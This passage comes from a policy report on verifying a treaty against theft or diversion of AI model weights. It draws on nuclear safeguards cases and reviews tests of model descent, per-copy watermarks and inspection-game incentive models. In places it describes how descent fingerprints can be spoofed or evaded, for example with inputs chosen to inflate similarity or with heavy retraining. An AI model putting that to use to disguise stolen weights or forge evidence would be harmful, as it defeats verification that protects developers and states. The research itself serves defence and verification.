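On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said that the government had not authorised the sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan kept Khan under house arrest and did not let the IAEA or foreign governments question him directly, although it passed on some written questions. Pakistan had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the IAEA had no right to insist.

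Khan withdrew the confession in 2008. He said that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000, which Pakistani officials denied. It is hard to believe that he moved equipment out of one of the country's most closely guarded programmes without help from anyone in the state. He could have bribed guards, relied on generals who tolerated the exports, or acted on a government order. His testimony is not enough to determine which, because he had strong reasons to please the government in 2004 and to blame it in 2008.

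Inspectors had found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which said they came from contamination on imported parts. In 2005 Pakistan supplied centrifuge components for comparison, and the IAEA concluded that the results, on balance, supported Iran's explanation for most of the particles. Such samples can support a state's account as well as contradict it, but these could not show who in Pakistan had approved the sales.

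The Khan case resembles a theft of weights more closely than the others because much of what Khan sold was information. He had copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s, and the original drawings stayed there. Investigators later found weapon designs on computers belonging to Swiss members of his network. Switzerland destroyed those files, though other copies may exist. A government whose engineers had adapted stolen or declared weights could also defend itself as Pakistan did, by saying that one employee was responsible and had confessed, and by refusing to let anyone else speak to him.

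### Iran's stockpile since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

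The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began. The most sensitive part was 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60 percent, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA lost track of material it had been checking regularly, rather than discovering a shortage in the books.

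In the weeks after the attacks, the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, asked for a special report on the enriched uranium. A letter of 30 July pointed out that the IAEA's check was already overdue under the one-month detection goal for highly enriched uranium. In Cairo in September, Iran agreed to report on the damaged sites and their material "at the earliest possible time". On 7 November the IAEA reminded Iran that its safeguards agreement required the report "without delay" under Article 68, Iran's version of the paragraph on possible losses and broken containment. Bombing a storage site seems to meet either condition.

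Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November 2025, the day the Board passed another resolution. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that the foreign minister complained the resolution had disrupted cooperation. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and it gave the agency no account of where the uranium was.

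There is little outside evidence about whether Iran moved its enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) reports that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The vehicles might have been removing uranium, or bringing soil and concrete to protect the entrance. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that in June 2026 Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the stockpile had not moved, but that impression can't replace a measurement of the material.

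Iran's claims about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan are even harder to check. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the attacks started. Iran later said the plant had been attacked too. The IAEA could not confirm this because it did not know exactly where the plant was. It offered to examine the design information in Tehran instead, but by November 2026 it still had not inspected the plant. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in the Isfahan tunnels, while a senior diplomat said its location remained unknown (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

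The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In June the Board repeated that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, according to a Persian text of the IAEA's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026). In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four governments behind the referral defended it as a mandatory step after the June 2025 non-compliance finding, one that the Board had postponed for more than a year. The referral was therefore not a finding that Iran had diverted the stockpile.

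The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 made no such finding either, but said the agency could not rule out diversion. Inspectors could not locate the 440.9 kg or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). On 18 November Grossi told reporters that he could not say where the material was or what had happened to it, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the next day. Russia wanted an end to hostilities and guarantees against further attacks first.

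Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Iran therefore entered December 2026 with the special report still outstanding more than seventeen months after the first attacks, although the IAEA's template for such reports allows 72 hours.

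Iran would have a reason to stay silent even if it had diverted no uranium. An honest report would have to give the uranium's location, and two IAEA member states had already attacked its storage sites and might attack again. The United States was also offering a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work. Grossi promised that inspectors would try to protect confidential information, but that would do little to reassure a government expecting an air strike. A state that was secretly building a bomb would presumably stay silent too, so the missing report is poor evidence either way. A state reporting a theft of weights might likewise have to tell its rivals where it kept the remaining copies.

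### Which evidence settled anything

| Case | First warning | Delay before the warning | Best test of the explanation | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THORP | Shipments did not match receipts | About 8 months | Camera in the cell | Explained |
| NUMEC | Shortage in the material balance | Unknown | Loss calculations; reported CIA samples | Disputed after 61 years |
| Plumbat | Receiver had no delivery | About 2 months | Ship docked without its cargo | Claim of loss false; no official finding on who took it |
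| North Korea | Samples contradicted the declaration | Up to 3 years after the first separation | Dating; comparison with waste | Declared history rejected; quantity unknown |
| Pakistan | Interception and inspections abroad | More than 15 years after the first sales | Confession, later withdrawn | State's role disputed after 22 years |
| Iran | Inspectors lost access | None | Satellite images | Open after 17 months |

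Accounts and delivery checks were good for detecting possible losses, but they did not explain a loss in any of the six cases. Whenever investigators confirmed or rejected an explanation, they relied on physical evidence that the suspect could not easily falsify, such as liquid on a floor, a ship in port or the americium in a sample. At THORP and in North Korea, they could get that evidence because they had access to the plant.

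Physical evidence was much less useful for establishing who gave the order. It could link particles in Iran to foreign centrifuges and perhaps uranium in Israel to an American plant, but the case against a particular government depended on testimony, ownership records or secret intelligence. None of those produced an answer both sides accepted. Similarly, a test could show that a military model descends from declared weights without showing who was responsible, because a thief's copy and the state's own copy start out identical.

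None of the six governments reported a theft of its own declared material to hide a diversion, so the cases only suggest how such a claim might be tested. The Plumbat buyer was a private company that invented a lost ship, and Pakistan blamed an employee for sales it could no longer deny. Only North Korea and Iran were disputing a loss under the full safeguards agreements described earlier, and both refused the access that might have settled the disputes.

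Six chosen cases also cannot show how often states lie about losses or how often they succeed. Suppose ten governments had hidden a diversion behind an invented accident and inspectors had exposed two. Historians would know of two false claims, both of which failed, and might conclude that such claims rarely work. Discrepancies with a dull explanation also attract little attention, which makes the famous cases look more sinister than the typical one. But Lyman reports that less famous accounting anomalies, at plutonium plants in Japan and Europe, also went unresolved for years or even decades, partly because the IAEA was reluctant to treat them as violations.

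## Experiments on whether one model descends from another

A descent test is a statistical test of whether one model was made from another's weights. It could contradict a government's account, as plutonium samples did in North Korea. But investigators need a second model to examine, so if a state reports only that two terabytes left a data centre overnight, they can't run the test until someone finds a copy.

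The choice of method depends on access to the suspect model. If investigators have its file from a seized server, they can compare the two sets of weights, or run both models and compare their internal computations. If they can reach the suspect model only over a network, they must rely on its answers. Most of the experiments below used openly released models with a documented history, so researchers could check their results.

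### Comparing the weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units. Training starts from random weights, so chance determines which unit performs which function. There is therefore no reason to expect two models trained from different starting weights to have similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning usually leaves the units where they were.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a test on this:

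1. Take the same layer from both models and read off the weights that feed each unit.
2. Pair the units of one model with the most similar units of the other.
3. Check whether the positions agree, so that unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability that two independently trained models would agree at least this well.
5. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

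The researchers tried the test on 21 public models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B. It identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. The p-values were below 10^-307 for models fine-tuned from Llama 2 and between 0.16 and 0.60 for four models unrelated to it. The test still matched Llama 2 to Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens (word fragments), more than a third of the amount used in its original training. It did not match two models trained on the same data from different random starts, so shared data did not cause a false alarm. The 69 results are not fully independent, though, because the 21 models belong to only six families.

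*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads a small sample of each model's weights and combines four kinds of comparison. The tool found the correct parent for all 13 derived models in the main test and wrongly matched none of 107 unrelated pairs. With so few test cases, its actual false positive rate could still be almost 3 percent and its actual detection rate as low as 79 percent, even if every result were independent.

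The tool also works on merged models, which developers make by averaging the weights of several others. Monarch-7B's developers had reported using 36, 34 and 30 percent of three parent models, and the tool estimated 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1 percent. But it reported no match for SOLAR-10.7B, a deeper model that its developers had made by stacking copied layers of the smaller Mistral 7B.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, did trace SOLAR's layers to the right layers of Mistral 7B. Their method usually starts with the embeddings, a table that gives each token its own list of numbers. It takes the tokens that both models share and calculates the rotation that best lines up one table with the other. Unrelated models need an arbitrary rotation, while related ones need almost none. Zhang and Goldstein compared their method with four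 others on a public benchmark, setting each to wrongly match 1 percent of unrelated pairs:

| Test | What it compares | Related pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Reactions to small changes in the input | 37.4% |
| REEF | Internal activity | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Directions of the weights | 94.3% |
| PDF | Spread of the weights in each layer | 99.2% |
| MDIR, by Zhang and Goldstein | Embeddings, then other weights | 100% |

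The researchers who ran the comparison also developed the method that won, so someone else should repeat it. Still, direct comparison of weights looks very reliable when nobody has tried to disguise the model. It also seems to work on large models, since the researchers' further tests correctly linked DeepSeek-V3.1 to its predecessor.

A false positive rate of 1 percent would be too high for an agency, because comparing one suspect model with 50 unrelated declared models would produce at least one false match about 39 percent of the time. Tests that produce p-values are more useful because the agency can set a much stricter threshold, such as one in a hundred million.

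### Comparing internal activity

Investigators can also feed the same text to both models and record how strongly each unit activates. Zhu and colleagues developed a second test of this kind, which works even when the models have different architectures. In many current models, each unit combines two incoming signals. The test pairs units across the two models by the first signal, then again by the second. If one model descends from the other, the two sets of pairs should agree.

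This test also identified all 69 related pairs. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, so a threshold of 1 percent would wrongly match about 1 percent of unrelated pairs. Zhu and colleagues could prove this error rate for their first test but not for this one. They also retrained each of the 32 layers of a Llama 2 derivative from scratch, one at a time, and the retrained layer still matched the original.

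The test also detected descent after pruning, which shrinks a model by removing parts of it. Meta had pruned Llama 3.1-8B to make Llama 3.2-3B, and the test showed which layers Meta had kept. In the first layer, it also indicated which 8,192 of the original 14,336 units remained.

Other measures of internal activity are less reliable. *FNF* (2026) reports that centred kernel alignment, a common similarity score, is high even for clearly unrelated models. REEF uses the same score, which may be why it found only 63.4 percent of related pairs in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) presents a newer fingerprint of a model's internal computation. The fingerprint's similarity score stayed close to 1 for every fine-tuned model tested, while two scores based on weights fell for some of them. But a score near 1 is useful only if unrelated models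 score much lower.

Test results also depend on the input text. In an experiment in *SELF* (2025), specially chosen inputs raised one test's similarity score for two unrelated models from 28 to 95 percent. A state that chose the inputs might therefore produce false evidence that another country had stolen its model. The agency should choose the inputs itself, preferably at random and after both sides have handed over their models.

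### Comparing answers alone

Checking whether a suspect model answers like the declared one is a poor test of descent, though it is the obvious approach when investigators can only query the suspect. Meta made Code Llama from Llama 2, but Zhu and colleagues found that its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did.

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues look instead for traces of the order in which a model was trained on its data. Developers normally shuffle the data, and a model retains texts from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. Investigators take a sample of these texts, measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and check whether the later texts tend to have higher probabilities. A model trained independently should show no such pattern,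 because the shuffle was random.

The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. Its strength is roughly the correlation multiplied by the square root of the number of texts. For a correlation of 0.01, that gives:

| Texts checked | Strength, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | about 10^-23 |

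Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most 10^-8 in all but six cases, so the test detected roughly 85 percent of them at a false positive rate of one in a hundred million. Three of the clearest misses were small models that fine-tuning had made noticeably worse. The test also worked, though less strongly, on an OLMo model after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training. That test needed 256 million tokens of queries, which an unfriendly operator would probably notice.

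If investigators have only text, such as messages from a hostile network, they can repeat the last part of the declared model's training several times with the data in a different order. They then check whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained versions do. With 640 tokens from a model of 7 billion weights, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. In experiments on much smaller models, the method lost its statistical power once the number of fine-tuning documents reached 1 percent of the number used in the original training. A match from text alone could justify further investigation, but it would be weak evidence for an accusation.

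Both methods need the developer's record of its training order. The agency should collect that record, or a hash of it, when a state declares the model, as it should with other reference data. It should also check the record against the declared model immediately, because such a check can expose an error. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence this way (a p-value of 10^-60) that a widely used Pythia model was trained on a different version of the data from the one in its documentation.

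Tests based on answers can also confuse theft of weights with distillation, which does not require access to the weights. *Stemma* (2026) introduces such a test and evaluates it on seven groups of related models, counting distilled models as relatives. *AttnDiff* (2026), which compares attention inside the models, treats distillation as a change its test should withstand. That makes sense for a company protecting its investment, but an agency would need to exclude distilled models because the treaty assumed here does not treat distillation as theft. Comparing the weights would normally distinguish distillation from theft, because a model trained from scratch on another's answers inherits none of its weights.

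### The Pangu dispute

A public accusation in July 2025 showed how a descent test might fare in a real dispute. Huawei released its Pangu Pro MoE model openly on 30 June, and on 4 July a group called HonestAGI published a paper claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Because Alibaba had also released its model openly, HonestAGI accused Huawei of false claims of originality and breach of copyright, not of a break-in.

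In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the weights vary in each layer for four parts of the attention mechanism, which relates the words in a text to one another. This gave four curves for each model. The correlations between the Pangu and Qwen curves were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

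Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab acknowledged that some of its code drew on open-source work. The accusers had also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code, according to zhangxinyue (2025). Reused code could explain the notice even if Huawei had trained the weights itself. Someone deleted the analysis from GitHub, but The Decoder reports that an archived copy survives.

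The correlation is striking, and the method has since done well. It is the test called PDF in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison, where it found 99.2 percent of related pairs. But the case against Huawei had weaknesses:

- Twelve models give little idea of how often an unrelated pair would reach 0.9.
- Each curve has only a few dozen points, one per layer. If neighbouring layers have similar values, the correlation rests on even less independent evidence.
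- Correlations within Alibaba's own Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so the score does not measure closeness of descent very precisely.
- Yoon and colleagues cite Pangu's 13 trillion tokens of training as evidence that their fingerprint survives long training. That assumes Pangu came from Qwen, which is what they were trying to prove.

Both sets of weights were public, which is better access than an agency could expect with a military model. But according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat the calculations while the press was covering the dispute. An agency should therefore choose its tests and thresholds before anyone makes an accusation, and measure how unrelated models score.

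### Marks in each authorised copy

All authorised copies of a model normally have identical weights, so a descent test cannot show which one leaked. A developer could solve this by training a different hidden mark into each copy. If a suspect model carried the mark of the copy at a contractor's site, investigators would know to start at that site.

In *KinGuard* (2026), the developer marks a model by training it repeatedly on a set of special texts. To check a suspect model for the mark, an investigator gives it the first half of each text and measures how well it continues, compared with texts outside the set. The experiment used three models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

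Other researchers have tested whether marks withstand ordinary alterations. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reports tests of fine-tuning, pruning and merging, with the marked model making up 10 to 90 percent of the merged mixture. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports tests of removing 20 or 50 percent of the weights, storing the weights less precisely, and fine-tuning on four datasets. Fine-tuning on one of those datasets used only 38,400 examples, and a military adaptation might involve far more training.

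An owner can prove that a model is theirs with one mark shared by all copies, but tracing a leak requires a different mark in each copy. Suppose each copy carried a different 64-bit code and fine-tuning changed 13 of the bits. The suspect model would still match the right copy on 51 bits. A wrong copy would match on about 32, and its chance of reaching 51 would be about one in a million. With a hundred copies on the register, matching the suspect to the wrong one would still be very unlikely. If fine-tuning scrambled most of the code, the suspect would match no copy well.

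Marking each copy would fit the copy ledger described earlier. Each marked copy would have its own hash, and a cluster that starts and stops copies all day could use one mark for the whole area. Weights stolen before the developer added the marks would carry none, so checkpoints from late in training would need marks too. The agency would also have to guard the list of marks, because anyone who knew one could put it in another copy. Even a genuine mark would identify only the copy and not who took it, since a state's own officers could have taken the weights from the contractor's server.

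### Shared ancestors and missed matches

The methods of Zhu and colleagues and of Zhang and Goldstein cannot reliably distinguish whether one model was derived from another or both were derived from a third. For example, Zhu and colleagues found that miqu, the leaked Mistral model, is related to Meta's Llama 2. Someone who compared only those two models might wrongly conclude that Llama 2 had leaked.

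The same mistake could happen under a treaty if a state had built its declared model on an open one. A suspect model might match the declared weights only because both came from the same public file. The agency should therefore also compare the suspect model with the open one, and look for similarities that could have come only from the declared model. Dated checkpoints might help show when the two models diverged. None of this would show how anyone obtained the weights, so a match alone could not establish who was guilty.

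A negative result is harder to interpret. One test detected SOLAR's descent from another model and a second test missed it, even though SOLAR's developers had openly described how they made it. Zhang and Goldstein also altered a small Qwen model heavily and continued training it. After 1.64 billion tokens their test found no significant match, but after 3.28 billion the p-value was 10^-4750. They think the new parts of the model had not yet trained enough at the earlier point to show the relationship. An agency that relied on the earlier result would have wrongly cleared the model.

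Few of these models came from someone trying to hide their origin. Zhu and colleagues describe the adversary they simulated as only "somewhat strong", and Bin Adil and Aamir warn that published attacks have defeated fingerprints once thought robust. They make no claims about an opponent who can retrain a model on a large scale, which a state with its own AI programme could presumably do. The detection rates above are therefore probably higher than an agency would achieve against a state that resists detection, and an agency should never treat one failed match as proof that a model does not descend from another.

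### Testing without revealing either model

A government is unlikely to hand a military model to foreign inspectors, and a developer may not want a rival's laboratory to have access to its declared weights. The test based on training order partly solves this problem. Investigators only need to query the suspect model, and Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that the developer could reveal the order of just part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles, though the test would be weaker with fewer texts.

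Comparing weights need not expose whole files either. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 5,000 numbers per token would have an embedding table of 750 million numbers, less than 0.1 percent of the model. Bin Adil and Aamir reduce each model to a fingerprint of about 1.5 megabytes. But they also worked out the recipes of merged models from the fingerprints alone, so a fingerprint can reveal how a developer made a model.

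A safer arrangement would be to run the comparison on an isolated computer guarded by both sides and the agency, using software that all three had inspected. The computer would report only whether the models matched and the p-value, and the three parties would then destroy its storage. The agency could check the hash of the declared file against its register. It would also have to confirm that the military had supplied the model it uses, perhaps by asking the supplied model and the running system the same random questions.

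Cryptography might let two parties compare their models without bringing the files together. In secure multi-party computation, the parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. This method would probably be very slow for two complete frontier models, but more manageable for fingerprints or embedding tables. The parties would still need assurance that each had entered data from the right model.

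## Incentive models: reporting, hiding or inventing a theft

A descent test can link a suspect model to a state's declared weights, but the state still chooses what to tell the agency. It can report a theft, hide one or invent one, and it will presumably weigh the consequences of each. Game theorists have studied similar decisions since the early 1960s, using models called inspection games.

### Games between inspectors and states

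In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is keeping a promise they have a reason to break. Dresher (1962) analysed an early example for RAND in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. Dresher's inspector can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as military goods from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests.

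Later work took its problems from arms control treaties. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes a first phase focused on a nuclear test ban and a second, from 1968 to about 1985, focused on nuclear material accounting. Theorists then turned to newer arms treaties and to the apparent failures of safeguards in Iraq and North Korea. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also covers auditing and environmental surveillance.

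A small version of Dresher's game shows why inspectors need to be unpredictable. Suppose an inspector can make one visit in two months, and a state can cheat once. The state gains 1 if it cheats undetected and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. It sees every visit, so after a visit in the first month it knows that the second month is safe. The inspector's best plan, from a formula in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), is to visit in the first month with probability 1/3. If the state cheats at once, it loses 1 a third of the time and gains 1 otherwise, an average gain of 1/3. If it waits, it can cheat safely only when the visit has already happened, which also gives it an average gain of 1/3. Any other probability would make one of these options better for the state.

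Dresher treated the state's gain as the inspector's loss, but in practice a proven violation is bad for both, because it means the treaty has failed to prevent cheating. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) allows for this and lets the inspector announce a strategy in advance. The state can't do the same, because it has promised to comply and can't openly threaten to break its word. Von Stengel shows that the announcement helps the inspector. The state complies while the inspector has inspections left and cheats once they run out, so an agency should always keep some in reserve.

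Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple condition for deterrence. A state does best to comply if:

chance of escaping detection < penalty ÷ (penalty + gain from undetected cheating)

If a state gains 50 by cheating undetected and loses 100 if caught, inspectors have to catch more than a third of cheats to deter cheating. False alarms raise this threshold because they make honesty less attractive. If inspectors wrongly accused half of all honest states, and each accused state lost 20, the inspectors would have to catch more than 40 percent of cheats.

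*Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a verification textbook, points out that the vast majority of inspected parties comply. If the same were true of AI, most reports of stolen weights would be honest, and a harsh procedure would mainly hurt real victims.

In these games the state decides only whether and when to cheat. Under a duty to report theft, the state can also offer an explanation.

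### When a false claim pays

The following model is original to this report. Its numbers illustrate the incentives rather than estimate them, and all costs are in the same arbitrary units.

Suppose a state has secretly adapted a declared model for military use. If it stays silent, the agency proves the diversion with probability d0, and the state pays a penalty P. If it reports a theft, the probability becomes d1. The state then also bears R, the cost of admitting a theft, which includes embarrassment and lost confidence in its companies. A false claim pays when:

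(d0 − d1) × P > R

Let P be 100, R be 5 and d0 be 0.4, so the state's expected loss from silence is 40. If the agency takes reports on trust, a plausible story of theft ends most of its enquiries, and d1 is only 0.1. The expected loss from a false claim is then 10 + 5 = 15, so the state lies. If every report triggers an inspection, d1 rises to 0.5 and the expected loss from a false claim rises to 55, so the state does better to keep quiet.

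A somewhat weaker inspection would still work. The state stops benefiting from the claim once d1 reaches 0.35. This threshold is below the 0.4 the state would face if it had said nothing, because admitting a theft itself harms the state.

A state that nobody suspects has little reason to invent a theft. If d0 is 0.05, the state loses 5 by staying silent, and even a false claim that everyone believed would not reduce that loss. The temptation to lie grows after a copy turns up. If d0 rises to 0.6, an inspection that gives a d1 of 0.5 no longer deters a false claim, because the state loses 55 by making the claim and 60 by staying silent.

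Accepting reports without checking them would also encourage diversion. Suppose the secret adaptation is worth 30 to the state, whether or not the agency later proves it. A state that could only stay silent would expect to lose 40, so it would not divert the model. If a false theft report cut the expected loss to 15, the state would gain by diverting it. Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that weak verification also gives states a reason to cheat before others can. The option of making a false report could therefore damage a treaty before any state had used it.

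### When a real victim hides a theft

A state that has really lost its weights makes a different calculation. Reporting costs it R plus k, the burden of the inspection that follows. If it hides the theft, the theft may surface anyway, with probability q, and the state then pays a penalty L. It reports when:

R + k < q × L

If q = 0.3 and L = 50, hiding the theft costs the victim 15 on average. Reporting it costs 13 when k = 8, so the victim reports. When k = 12, reporting costs 17, so the victim hides the theft.

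| Agency's response to a report | Cost of a false claim (silence costs 40) | Cost of an honest report (hiding costs 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes it on trust | 15: the state lies | 5: the victim reports |
| Inspects, with k = 8 | 55: the state stays silent | 13: the victim reports |
| Inspects, with k = 12 | 55: the state stays silent | 17: the victim hides the theft |

Strict inspection therefore deters honest reports as well as lies. A victim who reports also risks a wrong verdict. If the inspectors had a 3 percent chance of mistaking a real theft for diversion, the penalty of 100 would add 3 to the expected burden of reporting. At k = 8 the total burden would be 16, and the victim would hide the theft.

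In practice, the size of k would depend mostly on secrecy. Baker describes how governments negotiating nuclear inspections wanted to protect state and commercial secrets and to limit disruption and expense. Nearly all states still disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. In 2023 Baker expected states to make smaller concessions for AI, which was then a fairly low security priority, but thought this might change as the risks became more pressing.

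The agency can encourage honest reports by inspecting only some of them, chosen by lottery. Suppose it inspects 70 percent. The average d1 is then 0.38, so a false claim costs 43, still more than silence. Even if a full inspection costs the victim 12, inspections add an average of 8.4 to the cost of an honest report, bringing it to 13.4. Any inspection rate between about 63 and 83 percent would deter false claims and keep victims reporting.

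The agency would have to commit to the lottery in advance, for the reason Maschler identified. If the threat of inspection deterred every liar, all the remaining reports would be true, and each inspection would look like a waste of money and an insult to a victim. But if the agency stopped inspecting for that reason, lying would become profitable again. A lottery also has a political weakness, since governments would find it hard to accept that a rival had escaped inspection by chance after the loss of a frontier model.

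The agency could also make hidden thefts more likely to be discovered. At k = 12, raising q from 0.3 to 0.35 increases the expected loss from hiding to 17.5, just enough to make the victim report. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list whistleblowers among ten ways to detect secret training or data centres. They suggest legal protection, anonymous channels and financial rewards, and cite a US programme that pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the resulting sanctions. Because a government might stop its staff from contacting inspectors, they also suggest regular in-person interviews. Informants would also expose diverters, which raises d0 and makes inventing a theft more tempting.

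Comparing average losses may overstate victims' willingness to hide a theft. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, point out that people who report their own harmful acts exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one. A cautious government might likewise prefer a sure loss of 17 from reporting to a 30 percent chance of losing 50 from hiding, even though the second averages only 15. It would be less inclined to report if it distrusted the inspectors, because the outcome of reporting would then also be uncertain.

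### A report never excuses the state

A treaty could use four rules to change these incentives. The simplest is that a report of theft never counts in the state's favour. The agency would inspect the report and continue any enquiry into diversion as if the state had said nothing.

Under this rule d1 can't fall below d0, so a state that makes a false claim loses R and gains nothing. This holds however strong the suspicion already is, whereas an inspection with d1 fixed at 0.5 stops deterring false claims once d0 rises above 0.55. The rule also leaves the victim's inequality unchanged, because that inequality doesn't depend on a reward for reporting.

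The agency should give weight to what it can check, such as traces of an intrusion, and clear the state if those hold up, because ignoring a proven theft would punish the victim for somebody else's crime. A real victim could fairly object that a prompt, voluntary report is also some evidence of honesty, but if the agency counted it, liars would learn to report promptly too.

### Late reports cost more than prompt ones

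The inspection model in *Timely inspection and deterrence* includes a "critical time", the longest period in which inspectors can detect a violation and still meet the aims of the agreement. For stolen weights that period is short, since a thief might fine-tune the model within about a week. In one of the models in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992), the inspector's losses grow the longer a violation goes undetected.

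A surcharge on late reports would also make the most useful false claims of theft more expensive, because a state could avoid it only by reporting a theft before it knew that it needed an alibi.

The surcharge can't replace inspection, though. If the agency accepted reports without inspecting, it would need a surcharge of at least 25 to deter the false claim in the first example. A real victim that discovered its loss late would then lose 30 by reporting, and would report only if the penalty for hiding a theft exceeded 100, which is more than the penalty for diversion itself. With inspections at k = 8 and the original L of 50, the surcharge has to stay below 2, or late victims won't report.

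It is also hard to tell who deserves the surcharge. Laube and Böhme (2016) modelled laws that make companies report security breaches to the authorities. In their model, auditors cannot distinguish a company that concealed a breach from one that never noticed it. They conclude that it may be difficult to set a penalty that makes the law beneficial overall. An AI agency would face the same problem, because an honest state may not notice a theft for months.

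Counting the reporting deadline from the date of discovery would be fairer, but a state could lie about that date, or stop looking for thefts to avoid discovering one. The treaty could address the second problem by requiring each site to monitor access and outgoing data, and by penalising any site that switched the monitoring off.

Pressure to report has side effects even on honest companies. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, found that companies required to report breaches spend too much on detecting them and too little on preventing them. For model weights, some extra spending on detection would be welcome, but not at the expense of prevention.

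### Honest reports earn protection

The treaty could also reduce what victims lose by reporting. At k = 12, protection worth 3 would cut the loss from an honest report from 17 to 14, and the victim would report. The agency might keep the report confidential, send experts to help trace the copy, and agree not to penalise the security lapse. One of the House bills already offers companies similar protection.

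The same protection also makes a false claim more attractive. If R falls from 5 to 2, the inspection has to raise d1 to 0.38 instead of 0.35 to deter one. That is a small increase if the agency inspects every report, but it leaves less room for choosing which reports to inspect by lottery.

The agency could keep liars from benefiting by granting protection only after inspectors had confirmed the theft. Real victims would then value the promise less, because a skilled thief may have erased the evidence. If inspectors could confirm only 60 percent of real thefts, the protection would have to be worth 5 to a confirmed victim for the promise to be worth 3 on average. Confidentiality would still have to start immediately, because the agency can't make information secret again after it gets out.

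Immunity may also make states careless, since a government that expects it has less reason to pay for guards and monitoring. It should therefore not cover sites that ignored the treaty's security requirements, and it should not let states withhold logs on security grounds.

Kaplow and Shavell's work on people who admit their own violations suggests that the agency could also reduce the penalty for a state that confesses to diversion. If a diverter would lose 35 by confessing, 40 by staying silent and 55 by making a false claim, it would do best to confess, and the agency would save the cost of proving the case. But the reduction would make diversion slightly more attractive, because a state could plan to cheat and then confess. The reduction should therefore be small, and the state should have to surrender or delete the adapted model.

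### The state answers for every derived model

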